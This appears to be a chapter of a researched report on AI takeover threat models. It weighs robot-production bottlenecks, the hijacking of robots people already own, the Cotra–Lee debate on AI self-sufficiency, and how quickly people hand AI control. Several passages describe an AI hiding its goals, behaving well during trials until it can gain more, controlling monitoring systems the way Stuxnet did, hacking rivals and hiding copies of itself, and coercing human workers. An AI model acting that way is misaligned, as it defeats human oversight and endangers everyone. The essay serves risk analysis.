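Parts are scarcer than buildings. Each joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If robot makers bought every suitable reducer the world makes, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. To build 12 million a year, they would need suppliers to make 24 times as many of the scarcest type. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030 is plausible if demand surges, because making reducers takes precision but no clean rooms. Fingers would need many more reducers, and robot hands present other problems.

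Chips would matter later. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, which could be far too high or too low. On that assumption, 100 million robots working around the clock would need the equivalent of about 50 million H100s, more than the world was projected to have at the end of 2026. In the discussion below the essay, a reader suspected that chips would hold up growth by the fourth doubling, if not the first. The author replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so chipmakers could expand early to make up for long delays. This reply deals better with the cost of expanding chip production than with the time it would take.

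The same 100 million robots would draw about 100 gigawatts and their computers another 40, together more than a quarter of average American electricity use. That excludes the steelworks and smelters. In the United States, power plants have recently taken about five years to go from the connection request to starting up. A zone could avoid the wait for a grid connection by building its own supply, but somebody would still have to make the turbines, or the solar panels and batteries.

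The ground contains enough metal for several doublings. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per ton as ores get poorer, but this barely slows growth in the model. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the size of today's by current methods would use up most of what is left. New mines also often take more than a decade to go from discovery to production, but the model's estimates of construction delays are for factories that take months or a few years.

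Permits explain part of the difference in construction speed between countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while comparable projects outside China usually take at least two years. In the scenario, governments waive the rules, which removes this delay. In Forethought's July 2026 interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a physicist who worked on the industrial explosion series argues that output could double about once a year even under heavy regulation.

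A robot economy also needs reliable robots. People who have worked in factories say outsiders underestimate jobs like folding sheet metal, which is very hard to teach to a machine. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* answers that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. But a skilled operator wouldn't keep the robot's gearbox from wearing out, and in the $100 billion example, growth would fall from 80% to 60% a year if equipment wore out three times as fast.

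The hardest delays to avoid occur when making one tool requires another. A new reducer plant needs grinding machines, the grinding machines need very accurate spindles, and the spindle maker may first have to expand its own workshop. If each of the three steps takes nine months, the plant can't open for 27 months, no matter how much money is available. The most advanced chips depend on a longer chain of tools, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

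### How proponents answer

Proponents first reply that many of these delays are not on the critical path, because people can expand mines, power supplies and parts factories at the same time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* allows for construction delays and finds that they slow growth without stopping it. Robots working around the clock might build a factory in three to six months, and materials that arrive late in construction sit idle only briefly.

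The second answer is that robots would be profitable enough to overcome shortages of parts. A humanoid that replaced a $30-an-hour worker and worked around the clock all year would do about $260,000 worth of work. If it cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in six weeks, and even at $300,000 it would take less than 14 months. Investors would therefore pay almost any price for scarce gears, and the high price would bring in new suppliers. Wages and returns would fall as robots became common, but by then the factories would exist. Competition has already lowered prices for four-legged robots, with Chinese makers undercutting the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

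One reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another replied that an arms race has no natural limit. The scenario involves such a race, with each government building out of fear of the other.

The last answer is that people would do most of this willingly. Workers come to the zones for the wages, investors for the profits and generals for the weapons. The AI has to hide only what it plans to do with the robots later. Unlike Sable, it doesn't need to hide a factory or invent a cover story for each task.

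Parallel building and high prices can't shorten the time it takes to build the first chain of tools, so a million humanoids a month by the end of 2028 looks too early, even if superintelligence had arrived on the scenario's schedule. But parallel building and high prices also make a delay of several decades look unlikely, if AI can do all the work. The willing builders matter most for secrecy, because inspectors could count every factory and still not learn the AI's goals.

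### What economists expect

Most economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect on growth. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by a total of no more than about 0.7% over ten years. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe three possible paths to 2030. AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth on the most modest path. On the most extreme, it does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. That would be very fast by historical standards, but the economy would still take about five years to double.

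Amdahl's law is one reason for caution, because it can limit output as well as speed. If people still had to do 5% of the work of making each robot, a fixed number of workers could raise output at most twentyfold, or about four of the 13 doublings.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argues that people who forecast slow growth are predicting that AI won't automate everything. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson calculated that growth could jump from 4.3% to about 40% a year if machines eventually did most jobs. Acemoglu was estimating the effect of the AI he expected within ten years, so his figure doesn't contradict Hanson's, but it is a reason to doubt that robots will take over the last few tasks as quickly as the first.

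### What defenders could build

In his July 2025 response to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted much of the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objected that the AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. In the scenario, most diseases are curable by 2029, but people are still helpless against a germ released in 2030.

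Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, a slightly weaker one should be able to fit buildings with air filters, virus sensors and lamps that kill germs. Similarly, he argued that AI could help defenders find software flaws before attackers do, and that people could have their own AI systems to warn them about propaganda. He concluded that the world would be safer if no single group got far ahead of the others.

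Fast robot production strengthens Buterin's case. The United States has nearly 150 million homes. If a robot could install defenses in one home a day, 400,000 robots could finish them all in about a year, and the zones make that many robots in 12 days. But someone other than the hostile AI would have to control those robots, and in the scenario nobody else does. The American and Chinese AIs have merged, and the governments follow their advice. Buterin's defenses would have to be in place before the merger or depend on AI systems that refused to join it. The scenario gives little reason to think that every other AI would be too weak or on the wrong side.

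### Taking over robots that people already own

An AI might not need to order robots if people had already bought them for ordinary uses. The RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) compares a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee, because the owner has already let it into the home, warehouse or refinery. A hostile government, a criminal group or a misaligned AI could find a flaw that many robots share and use it to send them all new instructions.

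Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs could be slow if robots had replaced the people who knew how to do them.

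This route avoids most of the bottlenecks, because customers pay for the robots and spread them around the country. It also doesn't depend on a long chain of suppliers staying loyal. But the attack could only happen once before owners started unplugging their machines, and most of today's robots would be of little use in it; a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can't carry explosives. Robots from different makers also run different software, so a single flaw might reach only some of them. That protection is weaker where one company dominates, and Denain and Rivière put the Chinese firm Unitree's share of the world market for four-legged robots at about 40%.

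A hijacker could do a lot of damage this way, but it wouldn't gain an economy that could run without people. It would have to keep control of the robots, charge them and find spare parts while their owners fought back. An AI that already had its own factories, or a government on its side, would be in a much better position to use the robots.

To reduce the danger, Vermeer and colleagues recommend setting minimum security standards, designing robots for narrow jobs and banning the riskiest combinations of mobility, dexterity and onboard computing. They admit that most of these limits have an economic cost. A single-job robot is less useful to a hijacker but also less useful for building factories, so two governments racing to fill their economic zones would be tempted to ignore the advice.

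## Running an industrial economy with no people: the Cotra and Lee debate

A hijacker who seized every robot on Earth would still need people to make the spare parts. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose estimates Karnofsky used to size his AI population, has proposed a milestone for the end of that dependence. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) asks when there will be a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans died. She counts the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support the AI systems as part of that population.

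Reaching the milestone depends on where AI is already being used as well as on what it can do. Suppose an AI could run a power station, but people still do the job. If everyone died, the AI might not get robots to the station in time. Cotra likes that the definition takes actual use into account. She expects companies to hand over such jobs as soon as AI can do them, and she thinks anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

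### The jobs

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the work involved. Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could make their first extra copies without new hardware, by compressing themselves into smaller models or improving their code. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants.

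Over a longer period, the AIs would need substitutes for materials that ran short. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps with geomagnetic storms, the solar disturbances that can knock out power grids.

Until an AI can do all this, killing everyone would also shut it down, which might not deter an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. One forum commenter imagined a system with the badly written goal of minimizing human-caused global warming. Such a system might lose nothing by shutting down along with humanity.

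### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who disputed the chess comparison in the argument over Sable, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. The two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 discussion in Asterisk magazine moderated by Clara Collier.

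In an October 2025 interview presented in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026), Cotra said she expects that in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at any remote computer task. Those systems could use human labor to build robots for themselves. She thinks that within another year or two they could run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials without people.

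Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human physical abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. His median for the whole process is 50 years, so he seems to expect the prototype to take roughly 30 to 40. The two forecasts therefore differ mostly over when someone will build a good enough robot, and less over how fast factories could then mass-produce it.

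### Bodies or minds

Cotra pointed out that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand. The robots aren't very useful yet, and she leans towards thinking that the main limit is their AI rather than their hardware, as she does for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would quickly make existing robots useful, and factories would already be making more of them. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expects the hardware to lag behind.

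One way to separate the two is to have a skilled person operate the robot by remote control. If the person can do a job with it, the body is good enough, and a better AI could learn to do the same.

Something close to this test took place in late 2025. In September the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them in about three months. Holson had expected the hardest to take a year or more.

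Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company adapted its general robot model to each task, using under nine hours of new data for most of them. The robots learned to use a key, wash a greasy pan and make a peanut butter sandwich. A comparison model that had never trained on large amounts of robot data failed every task. Two of the hardest challenges were physically impossible for the robot because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

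These results favor Cotra, because better training enabled robots with simple grippers to do new tasks. But the robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average. At that rate, if a failed attempt does no harm, as when turning a sock inside out, and the attempts are independent, four tries are enough about 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the work, as dropping a silicon wafer would, a job with five such steps succeeds only about 4% of the time.

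Robots may also eventually need fewer human teachers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, Nvidia software that lets physical robots run their own experiments in what he calls a crude loop, similar to the one AI agents use on computers.

### The sense of touch

Lee's doubts about robot hands draw on Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes a video from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

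Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already spent decades learning how to record them so that a distant person could hear, see or read the original. Nobody has done the same for touch. Tesla and Figure, another humanoid maker, are training their robots on video of people working, which Brooks thinks leaves out most of what hands do. He also says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

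Holson works with Brooks, who had cited the 15 challenges as examples of what humanoids would need to do. Holson thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots had only cameras. A camera near the fingers can show their rubber tips bending and the bread squashing under the knife, and the model can estimate the force from that. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away but now says at least six. He says a robot may still fail if someone changes the table, the lighting or the sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take ten times as much data.

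Cameras are less useful when a robot has to handle objects hidden from view. When a reader questioned the importance of touch, Brooks gave the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and picking out the right object by feel. Repair work often requires the same skill, for example to find a bolt behind a pump. An AI economy could redesign its machines to reduce the need for touch. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs. But somebody would have to replace or modify the existing machines first.

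In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and other posts from 2026, Brooks still predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. A laboratory robot that succeeds half the time doesn't refute that prediction, but it casts doubt on his stronger claim that robots can't learn such tasks from vision.

### Wear and repair

A robot with good hands also has to be durable. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aircraft outdo birds in many ways, but nobody can build one that matches a bird's efficiency and can land on a branch. Matching the human body might likewise require technology that takes decades to develop.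 Cotra replied that very capable AIs might skip ordinary robots and develop small, self-copying, partly biological machines. How plausible that is depends on who is right in the dispute over nanotechnology.

Durability matters because the number of robots in service can't exceed yearly production multiplied by the number of years each robot lasts. "AI 2027" has its zones making 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028. At that rate, robots that lasted five years would build up to a workforce of 60 million, while robots that lasted a week would never number more than about 230,000.

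Frequent breakdowns are tolerable if robots can do the repairs quickly and factories can supply the parts. Suppose every robot breaks down once a week. If another robot takes four hours to fix it, repairs take up about 2% of the robots' 168-hour week. If each repair takes 40 hours, the share rises to 24%. Lee conceded that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could tolerate weekly breakdowns. Neither he nor Cotra cited figures on how long today's humanoids last in daily use, which would help settle this part of their dispute.

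### Why delivery robots aren't everywhere

Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunch with robots, which were boxes on wheels that traveled at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee isn't sure why. He suspects that they need too much maintenance for a business with thin profits.

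His other example is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which meant making a hundredth as many errors. The taxis now work, but Waymo still needs years to expand. Brooks reports that it has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Waymo also employs remote staff who can give the cars instructions and uses gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open.

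Lee expects many industries to follow this pattern. The cheapest approach is often to have a simple machine do 90% of a job and pay a person to bring it the parts. He thinks companies will automate 95% to 99% of the work and hire people for the rest. If so, the pursuit of profit will reduce the number of people needed for each product but may never reduce it to zero. An AI that wanted to replace the last workers would have to pay for unprofitable automation, and people might question the spending.

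Cotra thinks the AI industry will automate faster than food delivery. It faces less regulation than consumer businesses, its companies welcome new technology, and AI companies could buy up suppliers that are slow to automate. Once AI has the necessary abilities, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay its adoption there by more than a couple of years. Collier added that the makers of advanced chips have a much stronger financial reason to automate than a lunch delivery company does.

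Even Brooks was surprised by the growth in the total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It averaged 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very high for a complex technology. If yearly production of humanoids grew at that rate from 16,000 in 2025, it would reach 100 million around 2052, much later than Cotra's forecast and well before Lee's median. Growth can be faster in an emergency. Brooks notes that Germany first used the V-2 missile in September 1944 and launched 3,172 armed V-2s in the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe.

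### Restarting a chip plant

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Much of what the workers know is tacit knowledge, or know-how that isn't written in any manual. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

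Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Future AIs might also learn well enough to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, even if they did the job badly at first. Lee wondered whether automation would be so profitable, since it might save wages without making a plant run faster. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. Collier noted that American efforts to build chip plants have run into a shortage of trained workers.

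Lee's thought experiment, in which workers vanish without warning, is harsher than the situation Cotra has in mind. A patient AI could spend years learning from workers before it attacked, and it could start while it still depended on them.

Collier asked about the many suppliers further back in the supply chain, where there is less reason to train an AI for each specialized job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because they trained on a broad mixture of text. She expects training robots on a wide range of physical tasks to have a similar effect.

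Chips are likely to be among the last things a robot economy could make for itself. Clark describes a proposal for a robot industry on the Moon that would develop over six generations of manufacturing in "just a few decades". It would make all its electronics locally only in the sixth generation. A robot industry on Earth would start with existing chip plants but would have to keep them working.

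An AI would also find it hard to rehearse running an economy without people. It could run one chip plant without staff for a year, but the plant's suppliers and power company would still employ people, and the AI might not discover all the work those people do. If there are 1,000 essential jobs and the AI has a 99.9% chance of being ready for each, independently of the others, the chance that it is ready for all of them is only about 37%. A missing skill wouldn't be fatal if the AI could learn it before its supplies ran out, so the danger depends heavily on how long those supplies would last.

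### Living on what people leave behind

Well before Cotra proposed her milestone, a 2023 forum post argued that an AI can kill everyone and survive only if it first has robotic infrastructure that doesn't need humans. Nanotechnology would be the fastest kind to build and the easiest to hide. Without it, the AI would have to take over a country and build robots there, perhaps underground, until its economy was about as large as the rest of the world's before attacking. The author guessed this might take around a year and admitted it would be hard to hide. A commenter thought the AI wouldn't need to hide it, because companies would happily buy data centers maintained by robots and would help with whatever the robots couldn't do.

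Cotra and Lee, who discussed Stalin's rise, had also disagreed about supply chains. One of them argued that a takeover would destroy the trade that AI depends on. Power generators would fail within weeks or months, and robots would wear out. With little computing power left and fewer easily accessible resources, the AIs might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

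The other asked what would break. Suppose everyone is dead, and a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They can also build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years, well-kept chips may last for decades, and there are hundreds of millions of chips to collect.

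The AI could then rebuild the chip industry slowly, perhaps with simpler methods than people use. For example, machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are much easier to build than ASML's machines. They are so slow that a company would need warehouses of them, but that might not matter to an AI with no competitors. The first writer had assumed that the AI would depend on the power grid, and conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

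Electricity would be the easy part to supply. The 64-chip installation in the earlier example of a rogue AI drew about 45 kilowatts before cooling and ran about 260 copies. In a sunny place, a 400-watt solar panel averages about 80 watts over 24 hours, so the AI would need about 560 panels. Ten electric-car batteries would power the installation through a 14-hour night, though a cloudy week would take many more.

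The robots are a bigger problem. One skeptic suspected that each round of copying from scrap would produce less reliable and less precise robots. Suppose the first robot can build four others before it wears out, and each new generation can build only 70% as many per robot as the one before. The next four generations would number about 4, 11, 22 and 30 robots, and later ones would shrink. To avoid this, the AI would have to start making good new parts before its reliable older robots wore out.

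The answer also depends on how much computing an AI needs. The salvage argument works best if about one chip can support one human-level mind. If controlling a few robots took thousands of chips, the AI would have much less room to grow. Another commenter thought that even with 10,000 robots of the commenter's choice, an AI would find it hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new chips. The reply was that the AIs would inherit the world's equipment, including unused chips, and might not need to make any for decades. They might also start with a data center connected directly to a nuclear plant, and so have little need for the rest of the grid.

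The salvage argument therefore implies that an AI could cause human extinction without having a complete robot economy on the day it attacked, if it had enough robots to keep a few sites running while it learned to do the rest. But with few robots, one fire or an attack by survivors could destroy it. An AI that expected to have many more robots in a few years would be safer waiting, unless it feared that people would replace it first.

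### People with earpieces

Cotra also asked about a weaker milestone, in which people still do some of the physical work but an AI supplies all the expertise. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. She asked whether an AI population could get by with a thousand unskilled workers, and later clarified that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots.

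Lee agreed that this milestone would come first, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take far more than thousands of people, and at one point suggested tens of millions. People would have to climb telephone poles and go through crawl spaces to connect cables. If the economy needed something from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the 1% of the work that robots couldn't.

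Suppose an AI economy has 100,000 mines, factories and substations that each need one person on hand at all times. If each person works 40 hours a week, covering every hour takes 4.2 people per site, or 420,000 in all. The AI could reduce that number by closing sites or by letting less urgent jobs wait for a traveling crew. Lee's point about distance gives good reason to doubt that a few thousand people would be enough, but it doesn't show that the AI would need tens of millions.

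Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to work out the number and track how it changes, because if an AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find willing defectors.

Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. Lee hopes people wouldn't tolerate that arrangement. His forecast that AI self-sufficiency is a long way off is therefore a reason to expect extinction later, but it is much weaker evidence about when a takeover could happen.

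The workers would have some power over an AI that needed them, but how much would depend on what they knew. If the only engineers who could fix a chip plant went on strike, they could do a great deal of damage, but a worker who only followed instructions from an earpiece would be easy to replace. As AI systems absorbed tacit knowledge, people could lose much of their bargaining power long before robots could do all their work.

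### What would change their minds

Cotra said she would watch the quality of robot hands and how many humanoid robots companies make. She would also want to know why good robot hands don't exist yet, and whether $100 million would be enough to build one. If general-purpose robots made no progress over the next couple of years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. That would leave her other route, in which superintelligent AI invents something new.

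Lee would look at how many humanoid robots companies make, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The recent surge in production is already some evidence against his view, but wide use in ordinary factories would be much stronger evidence.

Suppose specialized machines take over more and more of the work in chip plants and power stations, while humanoid robots remain rare. Cotra would see this as progress towards self-sufficient AI, because the AI systems would need fewer and fewer people. But Lee would take the shortage of humanoids as a sign that people were still doing the jobs that are hardest to automate.

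## Whether people would hand over control or stop a takeover in time

Cotra expects companies to give AI a job about as soon as it can do the work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think people will hold back wherever mistakes have serious consequences, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). If they are right, a misaligned AI would have trouble getting access to anything important. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* presents the opposite view, that people will give AI access to everything important because it is profitable, and will then fail to agree on taking the access back. That essay is part of a series whose pieces represent their authors' views, not the institute's.

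### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI progress to stop. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, getting a person or firm to adopt it, and spreading it through society. Invention can happen quickly, while the spread through society takes decades. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines.

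Where errors are costly, testing slows adoption further. The two researchers had collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

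Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that a more capable AI causes a loss of control only if it also gains power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume it will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep AI from gaining that power. Companies can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. A system would also have to work reliably on minor jobs before it was given more responsible ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would not advance.

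The paperclip example deals with a clumsy AI better than a patient one, which would behave well during the trial and pay for the paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect AI tools to help detect it. But a trial period works only if good behavior on small jobs predicts good behavior on large ones, and it wouldn't for an AI that was waiting for its chance to take control.

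Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI has since beaten expert persuaders at changing opinions and raising donations. These results don't refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to donation tests because people often give to charity voluntarily.

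### Who sets the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Two days before the group started writing, for example, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

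The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their own latest models, and few regulations stop them. Politicians' staff can consult a chatbot without needing approval. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is a large omission for this dispute, since governments in "AI 2027" waive the rules for robot factories because of an arms race.

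The two sides disagree about how doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that such figures often mix risky uses with mundane ones, such as transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Enthusiasts often confuse having access to a tool with relying on it. But if the outcome depends mostly on a few companies and governments, the average doctor's habits are weak evidence either way.

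Narayanan and Kapoor have since said more about what could prove them wrong. In the guide, they argued that an AI couldn't remove the limits on its power by improving its own design, because many of those limits lie outside it. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity of that kind.

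In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan started a research organization, STABL, partly to measure progress towards self-improvement. Its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in a test of open-ended research. The three still expect people and organizations to change more slowly than the technology. But they also say that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, which makes those institutions a less dependable barrier than the original essay might suggest.

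### Two trading firms

*Takeover Not Required* predicts that competition will wear down any barrier to handing over control. Suppose two investment firms have equally good AIs for day trading. One has a team study and understand every recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply follows the AI. If the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

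A made-up example shows how strong the pressure could be. If each trade earns $100 on average, a firm that blindly follows its AI and makes 1,000 trades a day earns $100,000, while a firm that has time to review only 20 earns $2,000. That difference of $98,000 a day adds up to $49 million over two years, or about 500 trading days. Losses from following the AI blindly would have to exceed that amount every two years before caution became more profitable.

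In 2012 faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes, and the firm soon had to sell itself to a rival. But its competitors didn't go back to approving trades by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with MIRI's author about the two firms. They think that requiring a person to approve every decision usually leads to rubber-stamping or to losing business to a less careful rival. They would prefer a third firm, which lets the AI trade at full speed but limits how much it can lose. Regulators did something similar for whole markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Such limits protect well against mistakes, but less well against an AI that stays inside every limit while the firm loses the ability to trade without it.

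Competition can also reward caution. Narayanan and Kapoor point to driverless cars, where the careful company, Waymo, leads the market. Cruise took more risks and lost its license, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because harm from a news feed is harder to blame on a company than a car crash is. Harm from a gradual loss of control to AI would probably be hard to trace as well.

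MIRI's argument extends from the trading firms to the whole economy. In 2016 Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and everyone soon comes to expect savings like that. Companies want the best system available for each job. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be the best at many jobs, so people would probably have already installed it in many important places.

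### Automating the economy before losing it

A 2023 forum post turned the same idea into a story. An AI company relies on an AI adviser that it doesn't understand and keeps secret to protect its lead. The adviser hacks rival companies and hides copies of itself in their systems. It then persuades one company to build useful robots. The AI turns on people only after all the major powers depend on robots for their economies and armed forces. This happens within a few years, perhaps because the AI has stirred up a war to speed it up.

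The writer thinks automating the economy is the hard part of killing humanity. In this scenario, people automate it themselves, as they do in the robot zones of "AI 2027". The scenario needs no new weapon and could take 20 years. Slow progress would help only if people used the time to cooperate.

The writer uses the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings, to explain why nobody notices. A misaligned AI that ran the world's monitoring systems could likewise control what people saw. But Stuxnet didn't stay hidden. International inspectors at the plant noticed that workers were replacing an unusual number of centrifuges, though the inspectors didn't know why, and in 2010 a small security company in Belarus found the worm on a customer's computer. In both cases the clue came from a source that the attackers didn't control. The forum story therefore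 works only if the AI controls nearly every independent source of information or people stop checking those sources.

### Anthropic's code and Utah's prescriptions

Evidence from 2026 suggests that both accounts of adoption are right, but about different places. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

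At that rate, an engineer who reviewed code for a full eight-hour day would have less than 11 minutes to review as much code as an engineer contributed in a day in 2024. People can't read most of the code closely, so they have to rely on automated tests and other AI systems. Anthropic is now much more like the second trading firm than the first.

People are handing medical prescribing over to AI more slowly. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in October 2026 Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

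This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to start with narrow permissions and widen them as the system proves reliable. Each stage also involves less review. If none of the first 500 patients suffered a serious error, the state could be about 95% confident that the rate of such errors was below 0.6%. That is useful if the AI makes honest mistakes, but it is weak evidence about an AI that behaves well until it has more to gain.

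The contrast weakens the slow-adoption argument. Caution is strongest where regulators already treat errors as dangerous, such as in medicine. But an AI planning a takeover would gain more from access to an AI company's code than from routine medical work, and no laws governed the security of AI that companies use internally, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, TIME, July 2026).

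### The blackout that didn't happen

If people did give an AI too much access, they could still try to switch it off. MIRI's author accepts that this is physically possible but doubts that people would agree to it. When Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

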